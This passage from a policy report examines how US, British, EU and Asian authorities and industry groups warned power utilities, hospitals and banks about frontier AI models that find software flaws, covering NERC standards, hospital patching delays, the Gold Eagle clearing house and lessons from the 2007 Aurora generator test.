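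The energy authorities' public work on AI was mostly about tools that utilities use themselves. A week after the Mythos Preview announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) described a new testbed for AI models that help to plan and run the grid. In September, the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* publicised software that uses language models to help utilities find intruders. FERC's staff looked at AI during their 2026 cyber audits, but Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* highlights a lesson about the access that AI tools have inside utilities. Utilities need to control that access, but they will not learn from doing so how fast outsiders can now break in.

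The think tank IFP connected the May alert to Mythos Preview. It argued that an attacker who took over the software managing a data centre's power use could deliberately disturb the grid by repeatedly starting and stopping huge computing jobs. NERC seems to have had some of this in mind. On the day of the alert, it also published a voluntary guideline for large electricity users that recommends dividing up networks, testing them for weaknesses and coordinating patches. IFP wanted FERC to go further and give data centres a faster grid connection only if they met binding security rules.

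IFP's scenario is plausible, but it covers only one route of attack. As IFP acknowledges, a model like Mythos Preview also helps people attack power stations, transmission lines and substations directly, and much of that equipment is outside FERC's authority.

In July, Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that the White House had informally contacted the industry earlier in the year. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers seemed to be about to release models that could help either attackers or defenders. Officials urged utility executives to talk with the developers about how such models would affect their industry.

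Coe did not say when officials called, but if it was before 7 April, some utilities heard before the bank chiefs did. The industry also had a suitable forum in the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), a group led by chief executives that calls itself the principal liaison between the electric sector and the federal government. But a conversation among executives leaves nothing for the manager of a small-town utility to read, and nobody can check later what a company did about it.

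The Department of Energy has had one much stronger power since 2015. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order emergency measures on the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The law requires an attack or an imminent danger of one. A model that could someday help an attacker would probably not qualify, so the department could not have used this power to make utilities prepare in April.

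### Binding standards and their pace

NERC's mandatory cyber standards have more force than its alerts, because it can fine a company that breaks them. But the standards take years to write. FERC approved a new one on 19 March 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NERC had recommended the changes in October 2022 and filed the text in December 2024, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

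The standard covers "low-impact" systems, which make up most of the computer systems under NERC's rules and have the fewest requirements. Utilities will have to check the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC reasoned that a coordinated attack on several small sites can matter as much as an attack on a large one. Frontier AI strengthens that argument because breaking into dozens of small sites used to take a lot of skilled labour, and an attacker can now run many copies of a model at once.

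Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard was incomplete because it did not require utilities to respond to an intruder within a set time. FERC approved it anyway, noting that utilities must already have plans for handling cyber incidents. It also declined to order a new study of evolving threats because NERC's plan for its cyber standards, published in January, already covered emerging risks, which NERC had told FERC would include AI. This was a fair answer in March, but the plan has no fixed timetable for each recommendation, which looked like a serious omission after Mythos Preview.

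On the same day, FERC approved eleven other cyber standards, which make it easier for utilities to run several virtual computers on one machine. NERC had asked for them in July 2024, and they take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

NERC can move faster when it considers a problem urgent. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) reports that FERC told NERC to file standards for connecting data centres and similar loads by 31 December 2026. By mid-October the drafts needed only approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). IFP expects no enforceable duties for data centres before 2028, though Marshall reported that standards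 could start to apply in 2027. This timetable is about as fast as the process allows, and NERC had been warning about the problem since 2025.

An existing standard requires utilities to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. A utility then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk in some other way. It can therefore leave a flaw open for ten weeks without breaking the rule, and for longer if it has a plan. FS-ISAC, by contrast, was telling banks to think in terms of days. The 35-day rule does not apply to low-impact systems.

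A shorter deadline would be hard to meet. *NERC CIP-007-6 Patch Management in Real-World OT Environments*, by Doble, a company that sells equipment and services to utilities, describes how staff have to watch several suppliers for new flaws, work out which patches apply to devices in substations, and document every step. The device may control a circuit breaker, so the utility has to test the patch and choose a time when it can take the device out of service. Some devices need a visit from a technician.

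Power Magazine notes that patches for power-sector software have often taken months of coordination with vendors, and that models like Mythos Preview can now both find flaws and write workable patches. AI could therefore help vendors send out fixes much sooner. Utilities would still have to test each fix and schedule the work, and they will receive more fixes if vendors find more flaws.

### Local networks and small utilities

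FERC counts about 1,673 American organisations that must follow NERC's cyber standards. The standards exclude most local power lines and the computers that control them, so an attacker who wants to cut off one hospital's electricity may find it easier to start with those.

Some generators have also been too small for the cyber standards to cover. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* describes a hypothetical attack that begins at a poorly protected solar or wind site and spreads to similar sites through a shared network. The attackers then shut down the equipment or send it false signals. Each site falls below the standards' threshold, but together the sites could disturb the grid.

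Stricter rules would be expensive for small companies. FERC estimated that 406 small organisations would each spend about $34,000 to comply with the standard it approved in March, mostly on one-time work. Nearly any utility can afford that, but it pays only for basic controls and is less than a security analyst's annual salary.

Haddad also asked FERC for a federal task force that would provide small utilities with shared security services. FERC replied that this was outside the scope of the case. FERC was probably right about the law, but small utilities need staff more than another standard, and FERC's rules cannot provide staff.

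APPA runs a programme, funded by the Department of Energy, that assesses the security of public utilities and awards them gold, platinum or diamond status. APPA extended the first application deadline from the end of June to the end of July so that more utilities could take part, Coe told S&P Global. A voluntary scheme tends to attract utilities that already take security seriously, and a utility with one overworked IT manager may never apply.

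### Energy regulators in Britain and the EU

British law covers local electricity networks more fully. Under regulations from 2018, Ofgem and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero jointly oversee the cyber security of major energy operators, including distribution companies whose failure could cut off more than 250,000 consumers. They can inspect a company, order it to correct a failing and fine it up to £17 million. Ofgem also controls how much network companies charge customers, and has set aside part of that money for cyber security. It can therefore let companies use customer charges to fund faster patching, which neither NERC nor a bank supervisor can do.

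In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large electricity companies that run long-distance or local lines. Their boards must approve and oversee the company's cyber security measures. The company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident.

The EU adopted a separate cyber security code for electricity in 2024. It requires repeated risk assessments, from the whole EU down to individual companies, so that authorities can identify the firms whose failure would cause the most damage. Under the code, national authorities are also to develop an early-alert capability for the sector with ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. ENISA is a good choice for warnings about frontier AI because it gained access to Mythos in June.

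### What health authorities can require

A utility's cyber rules mostly come from one standards body, but health authorities divide the work.

| Authority | What it can require | Weakness as a channel for capability warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Hospitals must assess the risks to electronic patient records and protect them | It mostly investigates after a breach or a complaint |
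| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, also part of HHS | Hospitals that take public insurance must plan for emergencies and hold exercises | It can do more about recovery than about preventing an attack |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also part of HHS | Makers of newer connected devices must plan for patches and list the software inside | It regulates the manufacturer, and many older devices fall outside the rule |
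| NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care | NHS organisations must respond to serious cyber alerts and assess their security every year | A fine takes money from patient care |

The Office for Civil Rights has the best legal basis for acting on a capability warning. Its security rule requires hospitals to protect patient records against "reasonably anticipated threats". After a public warning that AI can break into weakly defended networks, a hospital would find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. New York's financial regulator can use its rule on risk assessments in the same way. But New York examines firms even when nothing has gone wrong, while the civil rights office usually steps in after a breach of patient data.

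In January 2025, HHS also proposed requiring hospitals to install patches for critical flaws within 15 days and for high-risk flaws within 30. This schedule was much stricter than the grid's, but it applied only where a patch existed, so it would have done little for devices whose makers had not written one.

The emergency-planning rules may suit frontier AI better than the privacy rules do. A hospital that takes patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, must have a tested plan for losing communications, and federal guidance lists cyberattacks among the causes. An inspector who knows nothing about Mythos Preview can still ask how the emergency department would work for three days without electronic records. As a last resort, HHS can stop a hospital's Medicare payments, but that could close the hospital, so HHS has good reason not to threaten this over a weak cyber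 plan.

A December 2022 law gave the FDA its main cyber powers. Anyone who wants to sell a new connected device must show how they will find and fix flaws after the sale. They must issue patches for critical flaws as soon as possible, outside the normal schedule, and give the FDA a list of the device's software components. If a frontier model finds a flaw in a common piece of software, the manufacturer could use these lists to quickly tell which of its products contain that software. There is no such list for a pump that the FDA cleared in 2015 and the manufacturer has not significantly changed since.

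None of the three American agencies runs a NERC-style alert system with a deadline for every hospital to reply, but the English health service does. The government's 2017 data security requirements for the NHS gave organisations 48 hours to confirm that they had plans to act on a high-severity cyber alert. NERC gave utilities a week just to acknowledge the May alert.

NHS England can also put security terms into hospitals' care contracts, and it runs a national centre that watches for attacks, which gives hospitals with small IT teams overnight network monitoring. The health department can fine an NHS hospital up to £17 million under the same 2018 regulations that apply to energy companies, but the government would be fining an organisation it funds. Money and staff from the centre are likely to achieve more than the fine.

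### Associations as messengers

In the United States, hospitals get many of their warnings through trade associations and standards groups. The American Hospital Association collects federal advisories and Health-ISAC reports on one web page. In early October 2026, its *Cyber Threat Intelligence, Alerts and Reports* listed a warning about hackers linked to the Chinese government, a critical flaw in Citrix products, four flaws in SonicWall equipment, a campaign against Fortinet firewalls and new guidance from the National Security Agency. It also included daily headlines and a daily ransomware tracker.

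This saves a hospital from visiting half a dozen websites. It also shows that a capability warning has to compete with more urgent work. Someone who has to patch a Citrix server this afternoon will not spend the morning reading a general paper about AI, even if the AI matters more over the next year. The AHA adds some of its own judgement through its cyber security adviser, John Riggi, but some reports require a member login.

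Some of what the AHA passes on concerns AI. In November it relayed an FBI report on attackers using ARTEX, which the AHA describes as an open-source AI agent built on a large language model. This was a threat advisory, because people were already misusing the tool.

The federal government recognises the Health Sector Coordinating Council as an advisory council for the sector. The council's cyber security group has almost 500 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers, device makers and government agencies. On 1 June the council published a guide to governing AI safely, which Riggi called "a must-read". The guide is about protecting the AI that a hospital uses. According to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), it covers corrupted training data, models that become less accurate over time, and attacks on the AI itself. Like Health-ISAC's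 July paper, the guide offers little help against attackers who use AI.

The guide was a large project, and the council had probably done most of the work before Mythos Preview. It also published a glossary so that doctors, lawyers and engineers would use terms the same way. "AI cyber risk" can mean an attack on a hospital's AI or an attack carried out using AI, and an executive who has dealt with the first may think the second is covered too.

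The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that writes standards for medical AI, set up a work group on AI cyber risk with nearly 100 leaders from hospitals, insurers and industry. The coalition said that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had "fundamentally changed" the threat, Healthcare Dive reported. The group meets every two weeks and aims, by the end of 2026, to publish a tool for assessing AI cyber risk and playbooks for defence and for offensive security, which usually means testing a hospital's own systems by attacking them.

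The group is asking the right question, but its deadline falls almost nine months after the Mythos Preview announcement. FS-ISAC took 12 days to issue its first advisory, which contained much of the basic advice hospitals need. The coalition could have sent hospitals a two-page version in the summer and improved it later. Its leadership council includes security chiefs from large systems such as Duke Health, but also one from Delaware Valley Community Health, who wants the guidance to work for organisations of every size. That will be difficult because a playbook written for a security team is little help to a clinic that doesn't have one.

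Hospitals do not have to follow this guidance. But under a law of January 2021, when HHS decides on a penalty after a breach, it must consider whether the hospital had followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months. The Health Sector Coordinating Council helped to write one recognised set of practices. If HHS recognised guidance on AI-enabled attacks in the same way, hospitals would have a financial reason to adopt it, and HHS would not need to write a new rule.

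### Why hospitals patch slowly

A hospital that takes a warning seriously may still be unable to act on it quickly. When Microsoft fixes a serious flaw in Windows, for example, the hospital's IT staff can update the office computers that night. They usually cannot update a CT scanner that runs on Windows until its manufacturer confirms that the patch will not affect the images or the radiation dose. The manufacturer may then want to send its own technician. Installing the patch against the manufacturer's instructions could break the service contract and would make the hospital responsible if the scanner malfunctioned.

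Next, the hospital has to stop using the scanner. If it has only one, stroke patients may have to go elsewhere while the technician works. Managers therefore wait for a quiet period, which is rare in an emergency department. When the technician finishes, staff check the machine before they scan anyone.

Old equipment makes this worse. A scanner or an infusion pump can stay in service for well over a decade, longer than the software company supports its operating system. Once support ends, there may be no patch to install, and the only complete fix is a new machine. A worrying test result from an AI company will not lead a hospital with a tight budget to replace a working scanner.

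The FDA does not normally need to review a change that only strengthens a device's security, though manufacturers sometimes blame it for delays in patching. The delays come from the manufacturer's own testing and from having to reach thousands of machines in different hospitals. The FDA could help hospitals more by pressing manufacturers to test patches faster than by sending hospitals another reminder to install them.

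Hospitals were falling behind on cyber risks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Healthcare Dive reports that people were already finding flaws faster than hospitals could fix them. According to figures it cites from the security company Fortified Health Security, hospitals dealt with only 6% of the cyber risks they had identified in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. The company sells help with this problem, and its clients may not be typical. The quarter ended a week before Anthropic's announcement, so the model cannot explain the fall.

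A hospital can take some precautions without waiting for a manufacturer. It can put old devices on a separate part of the network, so that an intruder who gets into an office computer cannot reach the scanner. It can cut off suppliers' remote connections when nobody is using them. It can also make staff practise a night shift with paper records, which takes no technical skill and would help just as much in an outage with another cause, such as a burst pipe in the server room.

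## Government clearing houses and joint task forces

The letters and advisories of spring 2026 told firms to patch faster but did not supply patches. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearing house to find and check software flaws and help get fixes to the organisations that need them (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The government announced the clearing house, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 14 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

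### Who runs Gold Eagle

Under the order, the Treasury leads, in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) also credited the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The statement refers to the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that Gold Eagle came with no new money.

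The Treasury would manage Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But officials had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted.

The Treasury is a strange choice for a clearing house that serves every sector. It has the security role for finance, and big banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but it has no such role for hospitals or power stations. The order gives the Departments of Energy and of Health and Human Services no named part in the clearing house. If a flaw turns up in an infusion pump's software, the Treasury has no particular way of knowing which hospitals own that pump.

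Security experts had a different objection to the arrangement. Researchers and software makers have built trust over decades with CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and they also have working relationships with CISA. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, argued that Congress had already given this job to CISA and that the government should restaff the agency.

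### From a bug report to a patch

Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free software library that a manufacturer has built into its patient monitors. Officials' descriptions of Gold Eagle suggest the following route.

1. The researcher reports the flaw through VINCE, a platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon. Anyone can use it, and Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes an option to report anonymously.
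2. Software and analysts check that the flaw is real and merge duplicate reports.
3. They rank it by urgency and pass it to CERT/CC if it needs coordinated disclosure.
4. Engineers from government and industry work on a fix.
5. The clearing house sends operators the fix, or advice on reducing the risk if they cannot install one.

Banks and hospitals care most about the last step, which is distributing information about flaws. At the launch, administrators were still building a system to do this without leaking the information, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

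Fixing the library does not fix the patient monitor either, because the manufacturer still has to put the corrected library into its own software, test it and send out an update. Something similar happened in 2021 with Log4j, a free logging tool inside thousands of products. CISA, companies and volunteers needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop.

Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself. A senior official told reporters that it would use commercial models, including Mythos, and would stop different teams from wasting effort on the same code. Moussouris doubted that it could prevent much duplication, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, but she thought the government might at least stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's work.

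Checking reports may also be less valuable than it first seemed. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He and others saw more value in telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Unlike a volunteer programmer, the government knows, for example, which industries a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into. In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

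It is less clear where a researcher should send a report. At the launch, officials presented VINCE as Gold Eagle's intake system. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA said a month later that the growing number of flaws required tools beyond VINCE, and described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel. The two descriptions may be compatible, but someone with an urgent flaw to report should not have to work out how they fit together.

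### What Gold Eagle has delivered

The White House said on 14 July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no figures. In mid-August Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. No public count of the flaws it has fixed seems to have appeared by early December, though people can fix flaws without publicising them. Moussouris had warned that "nobody will ever know if this helped" unless officials recorded a baseline at the start.

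Understaffing is one reason to expect modest results. Moussouris said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. In March the security company Mandiant had found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. A queue of several weeks would make that gap much longer.

Gold Eagle also has competitors. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard started Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase and others, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in July. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have a third scheme, Lightwell. Most people who find a flaw will still tell the software's maker first. Lorenc expects them to turn to the government when a flaw "needs national coordination". Gold Eagle would then receive a small share of all flaws, but perhaps some of the most important ones.

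A central list of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals, and the government's recent security record will not reassure anyone considering contributing to such a list. Luta Security notes that CISA's access keys for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reported on 1 December that bank regulators had defended their security practices in Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach did not necessarily affect Gold Eagle, which receives reports through Carnegie Mellon's platform, but a bank deciding whether to disclose its own weaknesses will probably have noticed it.

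*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) also cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that sharing flaws with Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, named industry participation as one of the programme's biggest challenges. The 2015 information-sharing law offers some protection, but at the start of December it was due to expire within days. A senior official had told reporters in July that without the law, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

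### Tools for small banks, hospitals and utilities

The June order also gave CISA 30 days to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools. According to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, community banks welcomed the news. The headline overstates the order, which requires CISA only to "facilitate access", and to the most capable models only "where appropriate".

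The timetable was also odd. The agencies had 60 days to design the process by which the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but CISA's guidance on access to those models was due a month earlier. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) explains that the work on defining and testing models is separate from Gold Eagle. A small bank therefore could not count on getting access to a model by taking part in the clearing house.

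CISA can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies. It can offer a rural hospital guidance and services, but both require money and staff time. The order makes everything subject to available funds. It also has officials look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, which is more useful to a software company than to a hospital that needs someone to operate the tool. Cybersecurity Dive noted that by August the administration had hollowed out CISA and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

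It is not clear how many small operators, if any, have received a frontier model under this promise. Many would have little use for one, because they cannot change the software they buy. A shared team that installs patches and watches the network at night would probably help them more. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that industry and government must be able to develop and apply fixes as quickly as the models find flaws.

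### Joint groups in Britain and Asia

Other countries relied more on committees where financial supervisors and firms meet regularly. Britain already had the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance co-chair. Its members include banks, insurers and the companies that run payment systems and markets, as well as the financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre. The group writes guidance and organises exercises in which firms rehearse their response to a major disruption.

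The group already existed, so the Bank could take up Mythos there within days of the announcement. Its voluntary guidance followed in June. According to Crisanto and colleagues, this guidance is that firms should fix flaws within days and sometimes hours.

Like FS-ISAC, the group can say how fast to patch because nobody has to enforce its guidance. Before the guidance goes out, its bankers can also tell officials which systems they cannot patch that fast. The danger is that they bargain for a timeline the slowest member can meet, although "sometimes hours" does not look like the result of such bargaining.

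The Hong Kong Monetary Authority created the Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks. Singapore formed a task force with its banking association, and Japan set up a public-private working group. A banking association can pass advice to its members, but insurers and brokers need another route, and so do the hospitals and power companies that use much of the same software.

### Joint statements by cyber agencies

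National cyber agencies can reach all of these sectors at once. The Five Eyes statement of 22 June, which advised exposing fewer systems and patching faster, was public. It could help the security chief of a mid-sized hospital or utility persuade a sceptical board, because the agencies were not selling a model. A supervisor with few technical staff could also pass it on without assessing the models itself.

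The June statement was much less specific than the agencies' usual warnings. In April CISA warned that hackers linked to Iran could attack the technology that controls industrial equipment. On 14 July, the day of the Gold Eagle launch, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that Russian hackers were targeting vulnerable networking devices in communications, energy and finance, S&P Global reported. A utility could respond to the July warning by checking its own networking devices that afternoon, but it would take longer to act on the June statement, which gave it a reason to ask for a larger security budget.

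### Developers and fixes

| Channel | Is the AI developer involved? | What a firm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory letters | Not directly, though it may have briefed the supervisor | A warning and a list of expectations |
| Information-sharing centres | Mostly through members that have used its models | Traces of known attacks; for new capabilities, advice |
| Gold Eagle | Anthropic said it would take part; the government has named no company | A fix or other remedy, if distribution works |
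| Akrites and Athena | Yes | Fixes for open-source software, often through a supplier |
| UK resilience group | Its usual members are financial firms and authorities | Voluntary guidance with rough speeds |
| Hong Kong task force | The announced members are authorities, banks and cyber experts | The main findings |
| Five Eyes statement | No | A warning and general advice |

Only a developer can answer some questions, such as whether its next model will be better at attacking industrial equipment and when it will come out. Anthropic executives may have attended the April meeting between US officials and bank chiefs. American Banker mentions them, but it places the meeting at the White House, while other reports place it at the Treasury. SC Media reports that Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to some of its threat intelligence. That should help officials recognise misuse,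 but it does not give hospitals advance notice of what new models will be able to do.

Developers also have their own interests, and a company that takes part can steer the discussion towards buying its model or play down a weakness in its safeguards. An independent tester such as Britain's AI Security Institute should take part too, and could tell a bank most of what the bank needs to know about a released model.

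Fixes are harder to provide than warnings, because somebody has to write and test each one. But a bank with a tested patch knows what to do, and its supervisor can check whether the bank has installed it. Gold Eagle was the most ambitious of the official arrangements in providing fixes. It will help least where no patch exists, as with an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports, and the scanner's owner still needs the general advice in the letters.

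### Governing by phone call

Trump was going to sign the order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that voluntary testing of models could turn into a licensing system and slow America in its competition with China.

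Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, did not object to a voluntary scheme but wanted its terms settled. Otherwise, they argued, officials would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, has called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that, without a settled scheme, the government would have to improvise when a dangerous model arrived and would overreact.

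Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The final version lets the government see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, down from 90 in the leaked draft. The government still acted informally after adopting this written process. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June in a private letter to the company, apparently after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The letter had legal force, so Anthropic had to comply despite the informal process. A bank in Toronto that relied on the models had no public procedure to follow and no obvious way to object.

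Gold Eagle has the opposite arrangement, in which the order is public but places no duties on companies. A firm that keeps quiet about a serious flaw therefore does not violate it. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so if the clearing house leaves a report unread for two months, the person who sent it has no legal claim.

People who defend informality point to its speed. Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on the day of Anthropic's announcement, while the order took eight weeks and the clearing house another six. They also point to trust, saying that companies speak more freely about their weaknesses when nobody is taking notes for a regulator. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues against having a state-run clearing house at all. It calls instead for disclosure led by the AI industry under widely accepted norms, with Project Glasswing as the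 example, and warns that a government hub would give officials a view into companies' private algorithms.

The argument from speed is convincing for the first week, because nobody should have to wait for an executive order before calling a bank. It is much weaker by the third month, when officials have had time to write down whom they told and what they advised. Trust is a good reason to keep the details of an unpatched flaw secret, including from bank examiners, as the electricity centre E-ISAC does with its enforcement colleagues. But it does little to justify withholding the number of reports Gold Eagle has received or the average time it takes to fix a flaw.

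Researchers already work with voluntary international standards, some of which Moussouris helped to write, that describe how to disclose a flaw and how a company should handle the report. Gold Eagle could adopt a deadline for answering each report without action by Congress. A legal duty on firms to report every flaw would be riskier, since it might overwhelm an understaffed centre with trivial reports and lead firms to have a lawyer review each serious one before submitting it.

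A public record would matter most for early access to models. Under the order, officials can help developers choose the trusted partners who get a model first, while the NSA decides in secret which models the scheme covers. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this lets officials pick winners and losers, and that those left out may be less prepared for an attack, but they think the security benefits are worth it. A hospital or utility would find it easier to accept being left out if the government published how it had chosen the partners, which it could do without revealing any security flaws.

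## Lessons from earlier cyber threat warnings

In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by remote command in what became known as the Aurora test. The government then had to warn utilities that hackers could do the same, though no one was known to have attacked the American grid this way. That makes Aurora the closest precedent for a warning about AI capabilities. The best-known earlier warnings to hospitals and banks were about software flaws that already had patches.

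### The Aurora test

A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. The engineers opened the circuit breaker between the two, let them fall out of step, then closed it, which forced the generator abruptly back into step. They did this several times, until the stress ruined the generator. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, an operator's switching mistake could do the same damage without a hacker.

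*Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman* (2008) warned that a hacker could turn a large generator into "a smoldering piece of scrap metal in minutes". Utilities can usually restore power within hours or days of an ordinary blackout, but may need weeks or longer if an attacker has destroyed the equipment.

The Department of Homeland Security began briefing industry leaders in February 2007, before the laboratory filmed the test. Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) reports that in March the department told a committee of NERC, the grid's standards body, about Aurora but forbade its members to discuss it with other utilities. The utilities did not receive a technical advisory until 21 June. A department spokesperson later said that rushing the information out might have created a threat where none existed.

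### Clearances and restricted labels

Classifying the details could have made the delay longer, because the department could then have shown them only to people with a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check. The engineer who sets the protective equipment at a substation usually has no clearance. The department therefore used "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive information that is not classified. Tim Roxey, who led the industry's work on Aurora, thought that classification would have made a quick response very difficult, if not impossible, because private companies own most of the infrastructure. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009).

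The less restrictive label removed the need for clearances, but utilities still got too little information. When federal officials interviewed a sample of them in 2008, every one asked for more detail on how the attack worked and how to stop it. By then, CNN had already shown the public the leaked video of the smoking generator. Some years later, Control Global's *Latest Aurora information* said that most people still had only the CNN footage. The original government report remained restricted.

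Secrecy did give nuclear plants time to protect themselves before Aurora became public knowledge, which Roxey counted as a success. But for three months the department withheld the details from engineers as well as the public, when it could have withheld them from the public alone.

### Nuclear plants and other utilities

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to nuclear operators on 20 June, a day before the general advisory, and asked them to report their progress after 60 and 180 days. An industry team held weekly meetings with representatives of every plant. By 20 September, the industry reported that it had completed all the work due by then at its 65 sites and on the grid equipment next to them.

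Roxey credited voluntary cooperation and pointed out that it had required no new regulation. He acknowledged that the nuclear industry is small, well organised and closely regulated. The operators knew that their regulator expected two reports, so their success is weak evidence of what a purely voluntary warning can achieve.

Other electricity companies received their advisory from NERC's information-sharing centre, now called E-ISAC. The advisory listed steps for the first 180 days, longer-term work, and emergency measures to prepare but use only if an attack began. NERC held conference calls to explain the advisory and admitted that it could not make anyone follow it. NERC also lacked a full list of contacts and relied on trade associations to pass the advisory on.

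The first of three attempts to measure the response came at a hearing on 17 October 2007, when Congress wanted to know how many companies had acted. The Homeland Security official responsible for cyber security said his department did not collect that figure for the electricity industry. NERC's representative said that the recommended steps were complete or under way across about 75% of the transmission grid.

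| Who checked | How | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NERC, September and early October 2007 | Phone calls and meetings | About 75% of the transmission grid protected, or work in progress |
| NERC, from 19 October 2007 | Written survey, with replies covering 133 organisations | 60% of the short- and medium-term measures complete, 34% in progress |
| FERC, from February 2008 | 30 interviews, typically six to eight hours each | Progress at almost every company, but much work left |

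NERC sent out its written survey two days after giving Congress the 75% figure. For each measure, respondents could answer "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". A company that had ordered one new device could truthfully choose "in progress". The replies also covered only 133 organisations, when about 1,800 companies owned, ran or used the high-voltage grid. NERC argued that the major companies among them represented more than three-quarters of the system.

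FERC, which oversees NERC, wanted to know which facilities each company was protecting, how it was protecting them, when it would finish, and why it was leaving anything out. In October 2007 it began seeking approval to make every company answer. The industry's trade associations worried that FERC could not keep the answers confidential. *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security* (Kelliher, 2008) reports that FERC chose voluntary interviews instead to avoid further delay, and that these began in February 2008.

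None of the companies FERC had interviewed by May had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted it in very different ways. FERC's sample was too small to produce a reliable percentage for the industry, but a day with a utility's engineers and documents provides better evidence than a ticked box on a form. In September 2008, fifteen months after the advisory, Kelliher told Congress that "in large part, the Aurora threat remains" (*Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats*, 2008).

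### Congress and the second alert

*Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), the record of a May 2008 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, shows how badly NERC had damaged its credibility. The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, doubted that anyone could find "a more disorganized, ineffective response" to a national security problem. His colleague Bill Pascrell wanted to consider holding NERC in contempt. NERC had told the committee that it gathered details at a meeting in St Louis, but none of the attendees who wrote to the committee reported discussing the repairs with NERC there. NERC's chief executive, Richard Sergel, accepted responsibility for the confusion.

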